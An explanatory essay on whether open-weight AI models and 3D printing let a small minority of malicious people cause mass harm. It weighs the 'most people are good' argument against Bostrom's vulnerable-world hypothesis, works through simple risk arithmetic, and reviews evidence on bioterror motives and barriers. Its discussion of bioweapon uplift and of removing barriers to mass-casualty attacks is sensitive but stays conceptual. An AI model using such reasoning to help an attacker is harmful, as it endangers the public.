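# Do 3D printing and AI put dangerous capabilities within everyone's reach? The "most people are good" argument and the evidence

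## The claim that most people are good, and the fear it answers

A general-purpose technology is a tool with many uses across society, most of which its maker did not foresee. Electricity and the computer are examples, and artificial intelligence (AI) is now another. Tools this broad are dual-use, meaning that people can use them for good or harm, and the maker cannot sell only the good uses.

An AI developer can hand over the whole tool by releasing an open-weight model, whose trained parameters (in effect a very long list of numbers) anyone can download, run and modify. The developer cannot see what people do with their copies or take them back. A closed model stays on the company's own computers, and the public uses it through a service such as ChatGPT, where the company can refuse requests and shut accounts.

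Defenders of releasing very capable AI models openly often argue that most people are not malicious, so a tool in everyone's hands will do more good than harm. Critics answer that a few malicious users may be enough to cause serious harm, and that AI, automation and 3D printing are removing the difficulties that used to stop them.

### What the defenders said

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, made the argument in July 2023 in reply to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper that proposed safety standards and perhaps licences for developers of the most capable models. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) objects that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose device against misuse, whether a pen, a computer or an AI model. A regulator who insists on that guarantee has to keep the model from the public and let people use only a narrow,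 supervised service. Somebody would still hold the full model, and Howard expects companies, governments and thieves to fight over it and the winners to end up far more powerful than everyone else. He would rather publish the models. He grants that some users will try to hurt others, but argues that "most people are not Bad Guys" and that most will use the models "to create, and to protect". He would still have governments regulate high-risk applications and consider securing sensitive sites such as chemical laboratories.

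George Hotz, who hacked the iPhone and later founded the self-driving company comma.ai, made the argument more bluntly in a 2023 interview. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for George Hotz*, he proposes to "give it to everybody". He reasons that a small group given a powerful tool may turn out to be good or bad, but if everyone has the tool, more good people than bad will have it, because "good outnumbers bad". He says he found 95% of hackers good and 5% bad, and the reverse when he went into business. Both figures are personal impressions, and Hotz admits that they may reflect his own biases. The figure for hackers supports wide access, while the one for business explains why he does not want companies as gatekeepers.

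In a 2024 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast with Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, Fridman said that people are "fundamentally good" and that open-source AI "just empowers the goodness in humans". LeCun said he shared the feeling, and added that many "doomers" are doomers because they distrust people, or distrust institutions to make people behave properly. Earlier in the episode he had made the more practical argument that bad people will do bad things but will not have better technology than the good people, so it will be "my good AI against your bad AI". He worries most about a few companies controlling everyone's information through proprietary AI.

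In a 2023 essay for his firm, a16z, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen dismissed four common fears about AI but accepted a fifth, that "AI will make it easier for bad people to do bad things". He proposed enforcing the laws that already forbid hacking, theft and bioweapons, and using AI defensively.

### Three claims and two conclusions

These statements combine three claims that need separate evidence: that few users intend harm, that the majority will protect everyone from them, and that restricting a tool leaves it in the hands of worse people.

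The claim that most people have good intentions is the least disputed part of the argument. Critics mostly accept it, as the history of the opposing argument shows.

Whether AI can protect people is a harder question. LeCun's example is political propaganda. A hostile government's AI would have to get past your own AI assistant, which would treat the message as spam. Hotz gives nearly the same example, a program on his computer that screens out persuasion campaigns by intelligence agencies. Both examples rely on a filter between attacker and victim. An infectious disease reaches people by other routes, and the examples provide little evidence about whether well-meaning people with AI could block those routes.

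Howard lists several ways around restrictions on AI. People can steal, bribe or blackmail to get a model's weights, which cost almost nothing to copy. In 2023 an organisation could train its own leading model for about $100 million, which he thought any of the world's 2,000 largest companies could easily afford. Volunteers might even pool the graphics chips in their gaming computers. Hotz likewise argues that unless AI is given to everybody, "the bad humans will get it". This claim could hold even if most people were bad, because it compares two ways of distributing a dangerous technology and doesn't establish how dangerous the technology is.

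Both Hotz and LeCun appeal to democracy, but the analogy is weaker than it looks. An election adds votes together, so 95 good voters defeat 5 bad ones, whereas users of a tool act separately. If 95 people write software or design medicines, their work does not cancel what the other five do unless some of the 95 build defences that succeed. The argument that a good majority makes a society safe therefore depends almost entirely on the claim that the majority can protect it from the rest.

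Defenders of the argument may use it to conclude that open access does more good than harm, or at least less harm than the alternatives. The claim that catastrophic misuse is unlikely is much stronger, and it does not follow from the first, because a technology could bring large benefits in almost every year and still carry a serious chance of disaster.

Hotz holds the modest view but not the strong one. Fridman asked him whether he agreed with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who thinks AI will almost surely kill everyone. Hotz said yes, though for a different reason, and then narrowed his answer. He thought people using AI would destroy "everything we call society today" but probably not the species. He would still give AI to everybody, because he prefers anarchy to tyranny. Andreessen goes much further and has no doubt that a world full of AI will be much safer than the present one if enough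 effort goes into defence. That most people are good gives some support to Hotz's position but very little to Andreessen's, which depends on the defence working.

### Bill Joy and the very small number

The counterclaim is that even if most people are good, one person or a small group may be enough to cause some kinds of harm, and new tools supply the skill such people used to lack. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that AI lowers the barriers to making bioweapons and to carrying out cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, so terrorists could mount attacks on a scale once limited to states. Biological agents stand out in this argument because they copy themselves, so a small release can grow into a worldwide disaster. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, have each developed the worry further.

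An influential early statement is Bill Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", published in *Wired* in April 2000. Joy was chief scientist at Sun Microsystems and had written widely used software, so he was hard to dismiss as an enemy of computers. He wrote about genetics, robotics and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules). The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000) reported that he thought these more dangerous than the twentieth century's weapons of mass destruction because they do not require massive research facilities. A nuclear bomb takes the money and infrastructure of a state, while an engineered virus might need only cheap and available equipment. Joy foresaw "a surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals", a phrase that Brown and Duguid (2001) quote in their reply to him, *Don't Count Society Out*. The American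 Academy of Arts and Sciences' *May / June 2000 Bulletin* (2000) made the same point, that the powerful technologies of the new century would be small, portable and usable by small groups, and so harder to control.

Brown and Duguid observe that Joy worried less about malicious people than about technology getting out of control, with organisms, tiny machines or robots reproducing without human help. His concern about open access is clearer in a 2006 talk, *What I'm worried about, what I'm excited about*, in which he warns that if society lets unlimited power loose, "a very small number of people will be able to abuse it". He adds that doing something bad is much easier than defending against every possible bad thing, and concludes that societies must limit access to certain information, including the gene sequences of pathogens, which anyone could download. His venture firm had also just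 raised $200 million to invest in pandemic preparedness and biodefence.

Joy's "very small number" and Howard's "most people" are compatible, since both men could accept the same estimate of how many people are wicked. They disagree about how much damage the small number can do, so LeCun's claim that doomers think badly of people does not fit Joy.

Brown and Duguid argue that Joy's forecast extrapolates from the technology and leaves out the society around it. In 1940 a physicist named R. M. Langer predicted that uranium would soon heat homes and power cars, though even he foresaw trouble if it reached "eccentrics and criminals". In 1974 experts expected some 4,000 American nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but the country got about 100. Costs, protest and regulation held back nuclear power, as they did genetically modified crops in the 1990s. This is a fair warning about Joy's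 timetable, since the molecular "assemblers" he expected within about twenty years have not arrived. It is less reassuring about a file on the internet, because those pressures worked on companies with factories, shareholders and customers, which a person who has downloaded a model does not have.

### Barriers, uplift and the 3D printer

Whether the small number of people Joy describes can act depends on the barriers they face. A barrier is anything that keeps a willing person from causing a given harm: a lack of knowledge, hands-on skill, materials, equipment, money or time, or the risk of arrest. Some of the skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and cannot easily pass on in writing. A beginner in a laboratory may follow the written method line by line and still fail, while an experienced colleague quickly sees what went wrong.

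The need for collaborators can also be a barrier. In discussing engineered viruses, *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) argues that frontier science increasingly needs large teams of specialists, and that a group that wanted mass death would have to recruit them from a population that mostly doesn't want it. Here the goodness of the majority protects everyone more simply than Howard and LeCun describe, because decent people refuse to help. But this protection lasts only while the work needs many people. Even if people remained just as good, it would disappear if an AI system could do the work of the missing colleagues.

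A tool's uplift is how much better people do at a task with it than with what they already had, usually the internet. Hotz and Fridman argued about uplift without using the word. Hotz thought that anyone serious enough to hire a killer or build a bomb would also be serious enough to find the information without AI. Fridman disagreed, saying that easier access reduces the friction, and he expected a jump in the ease and scale of real violence. Hotz then stated the worry more generally, that machines would give intelligence to people who have ill will and not much intelligence of their own. He replied that a society which gave intelligence only to good people would be horrifying. That may be right as a matter of liberty, but it leaves open how much an ill-meaning novice, a person with little or no training in the field, would gain.

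People often compare AI with 3D printing because a printer makes the loss of a barrier easy to see. An ordinary factory has tools for particular products, so a government that wants to control a product can license the factory, inspect its output and make dealers keep records. A 3D printer builds whatever a digital file describes, layer by layer, within the limits of its size and materials, and its owner needs much less of a machinist's skill. Rules for factories and shops don't cover objects that people make at home and never sell.

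In 2000, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the software side of this "technique propagation". *Some information is too dangerous to be on the internet* (2025) illustrates it with telephones: a few specialists who can cheat a coin-operated phone do little damage, but a downloadable program that gave free calls to anyone with a suitable mobile phone would be a significant problem. People can use such a program without having the skill themselves, and 3D printers extend this from software to solid objects. An open-weight model is also a file that anyone can copy, but it is more worrying than a print file because it can respond to new questions from a user who is stuck, rather than only describing an object that somebody has already designed.

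The comparison also shows that someone with a file still has to make the object. When Fridman suggested a 3D printer that could print another 3D printer, Hotz asked how it would make the chips, which need silicon treated with tiny amounts of other elements. Howard also relies on this difference between having information and making something with it. If a benchtop DNA printer could produce a dangerous pathogen, he would secure those machines. He admits this would be a big job, but says it would be much smaller and less invasive than restricting all the world's computers.

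## How few malicious users it takes to cause a catastrophe

The average person's character matters a great deal when small harms and benefits add up. One careless driver hardly changes a city's air, and one vandal does little damage to an online encyclopedia that thousands of other people correct. If most people do more good than harm with a tool whose effects add up this way, giving it to more people will usually help.

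The average matters much less when one person's action can decide the result. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian considers three ways people's efforts can combine to keep a shared system working. In the "total effort" case, reliability depends on the sum of everyone's efforts. In the "weakest link" case, it depends on the smallest effort. If each household in a town maintains its own stretch of flood wall, the water comes in at the lowest stretch, however high the neighbours have built theirs. In the "best shot" case, reliability depends on the largest effort. That case favours open access, because one gifted person with the right tool might design a vaccine that protects everybody.

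When a tool lets a single user cause a catastrophe, society faces a weakest-link problem, in which the outcome depends on the most dangerous user who succeeds.

### The chance of at least one success

The expected number of successful attacks in a year, E, is

E = N × m × s

where N is the number of people with access to a tool, m is the share of them who attempt mass harm in a year, and s is the chance that an attempt succeeds. If E is 0.5, an attack succeeds once every two years on average.

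The chance of at least one success is 1 minus the chance that every attempt fails. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − s, so if the attempts are independent, the chance that they all fail is (1 − s) raised to the power of the number of attempts. When s is small, this is very close to e^(−E), where e is about 2.718, so the chance of at least one success is about 1 − e^(−E).

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users. If one user in 10 million (m) attempted mass harm each year, there would be 120 attempts. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success (s), the expected number of successes (E) would be 1.2 a year, and the yearly chance of at least one would be about 70%. If s were 0.01%, E would be 0.012 and the yearly chance would be about 1.2%, which would grow to about 11% over ten years and 45% over fifty if nothing changed. The values of m and s are invented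 for illustration, so these percentages are not estimates of the risk from ChatGPT.

In both versions of the example, 9,999,999 users in every 10 million attempt nothing, yet the yearly risk is nearly sixty times higher in one than in the other. The fact that most people are good is therefore little help in judging the risk unless s is known.

The table gives the yearly chance of at least one success for other invented values, with N still at 1.2 billion.

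| Share who attempt mass harm (m) | s = 1% | s = 0.1% | s = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million (1,200 attempts) | over 99.99% | 70% | 11% |
| 1 in 10 million (120 attempts) | 70% | 11% | 1.2% |
| 1 in 100 million (12 attempts) | 11% | 1.2% | 0.12% |

The same figures repeat along the diagonals because only the product of m and s matters, so making people ten times less inclined to attack has the same effect as making attacks ten times harder.

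Everyday estimates of how many people are "bad" are of little use here. Hotz guessed that 5% of hackers are. If 5% of OpenAI's users were bad, that would be 60 million people. They might cheat, steal, harass a former partner or send spam, but nearly all of them would want nothing like mass murder. The 120 people who attempt mass harm in the example would be one in 500,000 of them. If all 60 million made an attempt, 6,000 would succeed each year even with s at 0.01%. Estimates of m have to come from the record of people who tried to kill on a large scale, and estimates of s from what stopped them.

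### Bostrom's easy nukes

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) contains the best-known version of the argument. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom attributes this to luck, since people have not been especially careful about what they invent.

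Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of physics in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. In reality, a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would have wanted to keep the easy method secret, but to persuade other physicists to stop publishing he would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the secret further. If the government had closed the physics departments, the expelled students would have tried to guess the reason, and some would have guessed right. The government could have confiscated batteries and sheet glass, but people would have hidden some. Bostrom expects that extortionists, nihilists, people seeking revenge and people who "just want to 'see what would happen'"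 would have destroyed many cities.

The people in Bostrom's story are no worse than those of the real 1930s. He changes only how hard it is to make a bomb, which raises s from almost zero to near certainty and gives almost everyone access.

Bostrom calls the present state of the world the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop an individual or small group from doing something illegal, even if more than 99% of people strongly oppose it, and no dependable mechanism makes countries cooperate when their vital interests conflict. People also have a wide range of motives. Some belong to an "apocalyptic residual" who would act in ways that destroy civilization even if they would suffer greatly themselves. The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless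 the world leaves this condition. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Bostrom does not measure the apocalyptic residual. He argues that human character and circumstances vary so much that some fraction of people would choose almost any action, however immoral or self-defeating. His argument is plausible for the destruction of one city, since people have killed for all the motives he lists. But a fraction can be above zero and still too small to matter. If only one person in 100 billion would release a disease meant to kill everyone, probably no one alive today would do it.

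The formula for E leaves out how much harm each success does, which also matters. Bostrom imagines a team of five semi-skilled people who need a year to build one small nuclear bomb. Terrorism would become much worse, but most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead spend the year making a biological agent that kills billions from a single release, he expects civilization to fall within a few years. The two cases could have the same E. If E is 1.2, the chance of five or more successes in a year is under 1%, so bombs that each destroy part of a city would be very unlikely to end civilization that year. With the biological agent, one success is enough, and the chance of at least one is 70%.

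Bostrom contrasts both cases with global warming, which is a problem because ordinary people have everyday reasons to drive. If only a small fraction of the people who could drive did so, global warming would not be a problem.

### Sotos's estimate of how long civilizations last

Some writers have applied the same arithmetic to alien civilizations. The Fermi paradox is that intelligent life seems likely to have arisen on many planets, yet nobody has seen a sign of it. In *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (2013), Cooper proposes that any species with the computers to build spacecraft will almost immediately use them to work out its own genetic chemistry, and that some individual will then design a disease that kills everyone.

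John Sotos's *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2019) models this idea with two parameters. One describes a civilization's biotechnology, in effect how many people could use it to end that civilization. The other, p, describes its psychology and society, in effect the chance that any one of those people does so in a given year. p takes the place of m and s together.

If N people are able to end civilization and each has a probability p of doing so in a given year, the chance that civilization survives one year is about e^(−Np), and the chance that it survives y years is about e^(−Npy). Its average lifetime is then 1/(Np) years. Sotos treats this as an upper limit because other disasters can only shorten it. Suppose, again for illustration, that N is 100,000 and p is one in 10 million. Np is then 0.01, so the average lifetime is 100 years. The median is about 69 years,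 meaning half of such civilizations would have ended by then.

Sotos uses data from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, to set the biotechnology parameter. Even with optimistic values for the other parameter, he gets a median survival time for human civilization of decades to centuries. He calculates that if a large number of civilizations had the same median, and half of those remaining were lost in each such period, about one in 10^24 would be left after 80 periods. Sotos thinks losses on this scale could explain why we see no sign of other civilizations. He compares them to the "Great Filter", the economist Robin Hanson's name for whatever keeps lifeless matter from developing into a civilization that spreads visibly through space.

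The arithmetic is sound, but the inputs are weak. A database of papers can show how many people work with genetic methods, but not whether any of them could end civilization. If none could, N is zero today and the calculation does not yet apply. The model also keeps the danger constant forever. If one civilization in a thousand found a lasting defence against engineered disease, about one in a thousand would still exist after 80 periods, rather than one in 10^24. Our failure to detect other civilizations is also weak evidence for the model, because life or intelligence may be rare.

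If AI gave all 1.2 billion OpenAI users the ability of those 100,000 specialists and p stayed the same, the average lifetime of civilization in the model would fall from 100 years to about three days. Since civilization is still here, either AI has not given them that ability or p is far lower than one in 10 million.

### Has the danger been growing?

Hanson, whose filter Sotos borrows, is sceptical of the vulnerable world hypothesis. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a response to Bostrom's preprint, Hanson (2018) notes that many people in technology go further than Bostrom and say the world is already becoming more vulnerable, because small groups can do more and more damage with guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes and hacking. Hanson says he has yet to see a data series that shows this trend for any of these harms.

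Hanson quotes Anders Sandberg, who plotted an index of weapons' theoretical lethality. The index rises very steeply up to the hydrogen bomb. Per dollar, however, the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons are about equally lethal, and the heavier weapons need large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do. Hanson also quotes a bolder 2012 claim by the writer Kevin Kelly that a person working alone can kill no more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago.

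Hanson is right to ask for data. If new weapons were steadily giving more power to individuals, death tolls from small groups should have risen long before anyone threatened civilization. But a period without a catastrophe is much stronger evidence against a large yearly risk than against a small one. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe were 70%, only about one five-year period in 400 would pass without one. If it were 1.2%, more than half of all fifty-year periods would, so fifty years without a catastrophe barely help us distinguish a 1.2% yearly risk from no risk at all.

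Sandberg's figure for lethality per dollar is reassuring only if attackers pay the full cost of their weapons. A reader commented under Hanson's post that thieves pay none of it. Someone who downloads an open-weight model also pays none of the large sum a company spent to train it.

The past may also be a poor guide to things nobody has yet worked out how to do. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen (2023) asks whether there are "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions for immense destruction that hardly any government could control. He argues that such recipes could exist even though nobody has stumbled on one, because chance tries only a tiny part of the possible arrangements of matter, and people who understand a subject can search in the right place.

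Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants would hardly know what fire was. But burning magnesium can take oxygen from carbon dioxide. Once the inhabitants had learned enough chemistry to produce a little oxygen and a strong spark, one of them might set the whole surface alight. Nielsen has made only rough checks of the chemistry. He also gives a real example. Admiral William Leahy, chief of staff of the American armed forces at the end of the Second World War, said "as an expert in explosives" that the atomic bomb would never go off.

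These examples show that a danger can stay hidden until people understand the science behind it, but not that such a danger exists on Earth. Nielsen accepts that nobody can test the hypothesis in the usual way, because it concerns every technology that people might ever invent. Its rough opposite, which he calls the Friendly World Hypothesis, is that civilization is extremely unlikely to reach capabilities that make its own end nearly inevitable. He complains that many technology enthusiasts assume this without argument.

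Hanson also worries about what governments would do if they believed Bostrom. He suspects that policies designed around extreme and unlikely events turn out badly, much as lawyers say that "bad cases make bad law". Some unlikely disasters call for more government and others for less, and weighing them against each other is very hard. Bostrom admits that he says almost nothing in his paper about the drawbacks of the powers he describes. Those powers include constant surveillance of the whole world, which he concludes would be needed to protect against every invention of the "easy nukes" kind. For biology alone he suggests narrower measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that customers do not own the machines.

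### How m and s can change

Surveillance is meant to lower s by catching people before they act. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that it may also raise m. Bostrom says little about who belongs to the apocalyptic residual. Ćirković warns against treating it as a fixed group, because experiences turn people into members, and he thinks totalitarian rule is an important one. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. She sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity, and later invites aliens to invade Earth.

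Ćirković fears a vicious circle in which tighter surveillance leads to totalitarianism and creates more of the people it was supposed to stop. If a surveillance system halved s but doubled m, E would not change. But his main illustration is a novel, and he does not estimate how many people repression radicalises, or how many of them would want to kill everyone rather than just the officials who wronged them. His argument is a good reason to account for the effect on m before building such a system, but it does not show that the increase in m would outweigh the reduction in s. He offers his proposals, which include working to deradicalise people, as additions to Bostrom's.

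His other proposal is to map possible technologies in advance, so that societies can identify the black balls and leave them in the urn. Nielsen's notes suggest a difficulty with this, which is that knowing something is possible can be most of what a person needs to find it. He compares recipes for ruin to demons that people summon by saying their true names. A detailed map of the most dangerous inventions would also help people who want to use them to do harm.

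The value of s depends on a society's defences as well as on the tool. Nielsen points out that fire is much less dangerous in a society with fire engines, building codes and fire-resistant materials. Whether a germ causes a pandemic likewise depends partly on how well people's immune systems can already fight it. An unaltered AI model could therefore be more dangerous in one decade than in another.

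A first successful attack would probably change both numbers. Bostrom expects it to make the idea of such attacks far more prominent, so more people would think of trying one and m would rise. Governments would also react by restricting materials and watching for imitators, which should lower s. Society has some time to learn from the first attack if each one destroys a single city, but not if the first is a disease that kills billions. In that case, the values of m and s before any attack are the ones that matter.

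### What the formula leaves out

The 70% figure in the example is correct only if the 120 attempts succeed or fail independently. But real attackers may all use the same published method or the same AI model. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the method works for everyone and a 99% chance that it works for no one. The expected number of successes is still 1.2, but the chance of any success in the year falls from 70% to 1%, and if one attack succeeds, all 120 do. Shared methods can therefore make a catastrophe much less likely but much worse if it happens. People also work in groups, which reduces the number of attempts, since five conspirators with one plan make only one.

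The 1.2 billion people in the example are users of OpenAI's services. Most of them write emails or ask about homework and never use a dangerous capability. Adding 100 million users would raise N by 8%, but it would raise the risk by 8% only if the new users were as likely as the existing ones to attempt mass harm, and as likely to succeed.

Some people who attempt an attack with AI would have tried without it. The marginal risk of a tool is the harm it adds beyond what was already possible, so the relevant quantity is the change in E. If the same 120 people would have made attempts anyway, and AI doubled each person's chance of success from 0.005% to 0.01%, the yearly chance of a catastrophe would rise from about 0.6% to 1.2%, and AI would be responsible for half of the final figure.

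A harder problem is that skill and the wish to kill may not be independent. Suppose that 1% of users are experts who would always succeed and the rest would always fail. The yearly risk is 70%, with s at 1%, only if the 120 people who want to kill are as likely as other users to be experts. If none of them is an expert, the risk is zero. If a tool then made all 120 experts, every attempt could succeed, even though no one had become more malicious.

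Amodei fears something similar. In an essay that Gizmodo quotes, he describes a "disturbed loner" who wants to kill but "lacks the discipline or skill", and says AI would raise this person to the level of a virologist with a doctorate. Years of scientific training may have protected the public partly by screening out such people. In passages that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reproduces, Amodei says he would bet against attacks happening as soon as they become widely possible, but he worries about small chances "added up across millions of people" over a few years. His argument works even if most people remain as good as they are now, provided AI can replace scientific training, including the tacit knowledge that comes with it.

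## Who wants to kill on a large scale, and what weapons they choose

Nobody has counted the people who want to kill on a large scale. Researchers count attacks, and an attack enters their data only if somebody wanted to carry it out, had the means and got far enough for others to notice. Anyone estimating m, the share of people who attempt mass harm in a year, has to infer it from figures that reflect both motive and ability.

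### What the attack record counts

The Global Terrorism Database, which researchers at the University of Maryland built from news reports, covers attacks by non-state groups and individuals since 1970. The great majority of these attacks involve explosives or firearms, and most kill few people or nobody. The database excludes plots that were never attempted. The Associated Press, USA Today and Northeastern University keep a database of mass killings in the United States, defined as at least four deaths within 24 hours, not counting the attacker's. Guns are the usual weapon, and many of the cases are family murders. Neither database records how many people the attacker wanted to kill, so a man who hoped to kill thousands but shot four is counted the same as one who wanted to kill only those four.

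Attackers can kill far fewer people than they intend to. In *Agential Risks*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2016) recounts that the two students who attacked Columbine High School in Colorado in 1999 wanted an attack as spectacular as the Oklahoma City bombing four years earlier. They built dozens of bombs and brought guns. Their largest bombs failed, and they killed 13 people. If those bombs had worked, all 488 students in the cafeteria might have died.

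Even the largest terrorist attacks are small compared with the disasters that worry Bostrom and Amodei. Jeff Kaufman (2023), in *Out-of-distribution Bioattacks*, puts the death toll of the deadliest terrorist attack, on 11 September 2001, at about 3,000, and that of the deadliest biological attack by an individual or small group at five. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) uses such figures to estimate the risk of extinction. Casualties from terrorism roughly follow a power law, in which each tenfold increase in size makes an attack rarer by the same factor. For chemical and biological attacks that factor is about three, so an attack with more than 1,000 casualties is about 30 times less likely than one that kills a single person. If this pattern held at every scale, about one attack in 70,000 would kill more than 5 billion people. If there were one attack a year, and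 an attack of that size had a 10% chance of leading to extinction, the yearly risk would be about one in 700,000.

The paper fairly calls this method "naive". The largest attacks in the data have thousands of casualties, but the calculation assumes the same pattern holds for attacks a million times larger.

Kaufman, who works on detecting engineered pandemics, objects to the power law for a different reason. Most terrorists use violence to get something from the living. Someone who thinks animals or the natural world would be better off without humans may want humanity to go extinct and still regard every death as a tragedy. That person has no reason to kill fifty people, because it would cause suffering without bringing extinction closer. Such people would therefore not appear in the data until they could cause extinction. This is a good reason to distrust the power law, but their absence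 from the data also means nobody can show that the motive is common. Kaufman says these views are "not that rare" but gives no number.

AI companies can observe some attempts at misuse directly, but they face a similar problem. Goldstein and Sastry (2024) point out in *The PPOu Framework* that attackers' intentions are hard to determine and that people who plan harm try to hide it, so the known cases are a skewed sample.

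### People who would destroy humanity

In *Who would destroy the world?*, Torres (2016) asked who would press a "doomsday button" if everyone on Earth had one. To cause human extinction on purpose, a person would have to accept their own death and want everyone else to die too. That rules out nearly all states and political terrorists. Torres notes, for example, that the Irish Republican Army could hardly have reclaimed Northern Ireland by wiping out humanity.

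The people who remain have different motives. Some religious believers think the world must be destroyed to be saved. A few radical environmentalists see humanity as a disease of the planet. Negative utilitarians believe morality is about reducing suffering, and a strict one might conclude that the best available world has no people in it. Torres worries most about "idiosyncratic" attackers with private grievances, such as school shooters, because this group probably has the most potential members.

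Torres found no notable group that wanted both its own death and everyone else's. The 39 members of the Heaven's Gate cult who died in 1997 killed only themselves, and apocalyptic groups that planned violence against others mostly expected to survive it. *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) describes a radical environmental group called RISE that meant to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a small band of its own. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, hoped to set off an apocalyptic war. Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that the ambition of such groups has "vastly outweighed their capability", and rate the chance of terrorists causing existential harm as extremely low in the near to medium term.

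Kallenborn and Ackerman are less optimistic about individuals. In a world of roughly 8 billion people, they are almost certain that a few will see human extinction as the solution to their problems. But one person is far less likely to succeed than a group, and a group needs a shared belief that justifies killing everyone, which few ideologies provide. For example, they know of no violent group that has adopted negative utilitarianism.

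Torres's evidence is a set of cases, with judgements about what the people involved would have done with better weapons. Torres thinks the Columbine attackers would plausibly have pressed the button, and so would James Lee, who took hostages at the Discovery Channel's headquarters in 2010 and wanted people to stop having children. These are guesses about men who are now dead, and there are reasons to doubt them. Someone who hates his classmates may not want to kill strangers on another continent, and someone who does want to may back out once he has the means.

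Another of Torres's cases suggests that great anger need not lead to murder. Marvin Heemeyer, a Colorado welder with a grudge over a zoning dispute, armoured a bulldozer, added gun ports, and spent over two hours in 2004 knocking down buildings in his town. He was the only person who died. Residents who sympathised with him said he had gone out of his way not to hurt anyone.

In *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, Torres (2023) later sorted such people by their goal: killing a large part of the population, ending civilization, starting a global war, or causing human extinction. The goal affects the choice of weapon. Ted Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, wanted to bring down industrial society but did not want humans to go extinct, so a weapon that killed everyone would have defeated his purpose.

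Torres also believes that many more people could cause a catastrophe by accident than would cause one deliberately. If 500 people each had a 1% chance per decade of pressing a doomsday button by mistake, the chance that at least one of them would press it in a decade would be over 99%. These numbers are invented, but the argument that most people are good doesn't address this risk, because good intentions don't make such accidents less likely.

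### Why most attackers use simple weapons

Guns, knives and vehicles are familiar and usually work. The Columbine attackers put great effort into bombs but killed with guns. A simple weapon also lets an angry person act the same day, before the anger fades or a relative notices something. In *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (2021), the British astronomer and the Harvard psychologist observe that mishaps, incompetence, defection and surveillance tend to derail complex plots. Each extra month or helper makes such a failure more likely.

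Rees and Pinker expect governments, and terrorist groups with specific aims, to hold back from biological weapons because nobody can predict where they will spread. A separatist who wants territory or a hostage-taker who wants concessions won't get them from a disease that may kill their own supporters. *Dual-Use Research and Technological Diffusion* (2011) suggests that "low tech" methods may be especially attractive to people who do consider biological weapons, although debates about biosecurity concentrate on advanced research.

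This preference for simple weapons could mean that few attackers want anything worse, or that they use what they can get. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes the second view. It attributes the rarity of bioterrorism mostly to technological limits and holds that large numbers of people and groups would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the means were widely available. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report on lone attackers and epidemics, also says that technical barriers currently make such attacks very unlikely. But barriers can stop the people who try even if few people want to. In the Combating Terrorism Center's *A View from the CT Foxhole*, the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy gives some weight to both explanations, listing an inherited cultural prohibition on using biology as a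 weapon alongside the difficulty of the work for beginners and the tacit knowledge it requires.

AI would affect some of these reasons more than others. It might make a complicated weapon more reliable and quicker to build, and it might keep a plot secret by replacing some of the helpers. It would not give a separatist a reason to want a pandemic. The people who would switch weapons are those who already want far more deaths than they can cause, as the Columbine attackers and Aum Shinrikyo did. The two sides disagree about how many such people there are, and the record of past attacks cannot settle the question.

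### The bet between Rees and Pinker

Rees and Pinker bet on a version of this question. Rees, who first wrote about the hazard in 2002, offered a wager on the Long Bets website that "bioterror or bioerror will lead to one million casualties in a single event". Bioerror means an accident with effects like those of an attack. The event had to fall within a six-month period starting no later than 31 December 2020. Casualties included people who needed hospital treatment, and natural pandemics did not count. Pinker accepted the bet in 2017 for $400, with the winnings going to charity.

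Pinker argued that an extreme and specific kind of event that has never happened is unlikely to happen. He said that few people are eager for senseless destruction, and fewer still have "the knowledge, skill, intelligence and discipline to engineer a superbug". He also thought that people take pessimists more seriously than optimists, which inflates predictions of doom. Rees, who said he fervently hoped to lose their bet, replied that one sudden loss can wipe out years of gradual gains, as in financial markets, and that a single successful attack is too many if the damage spreads around the world.

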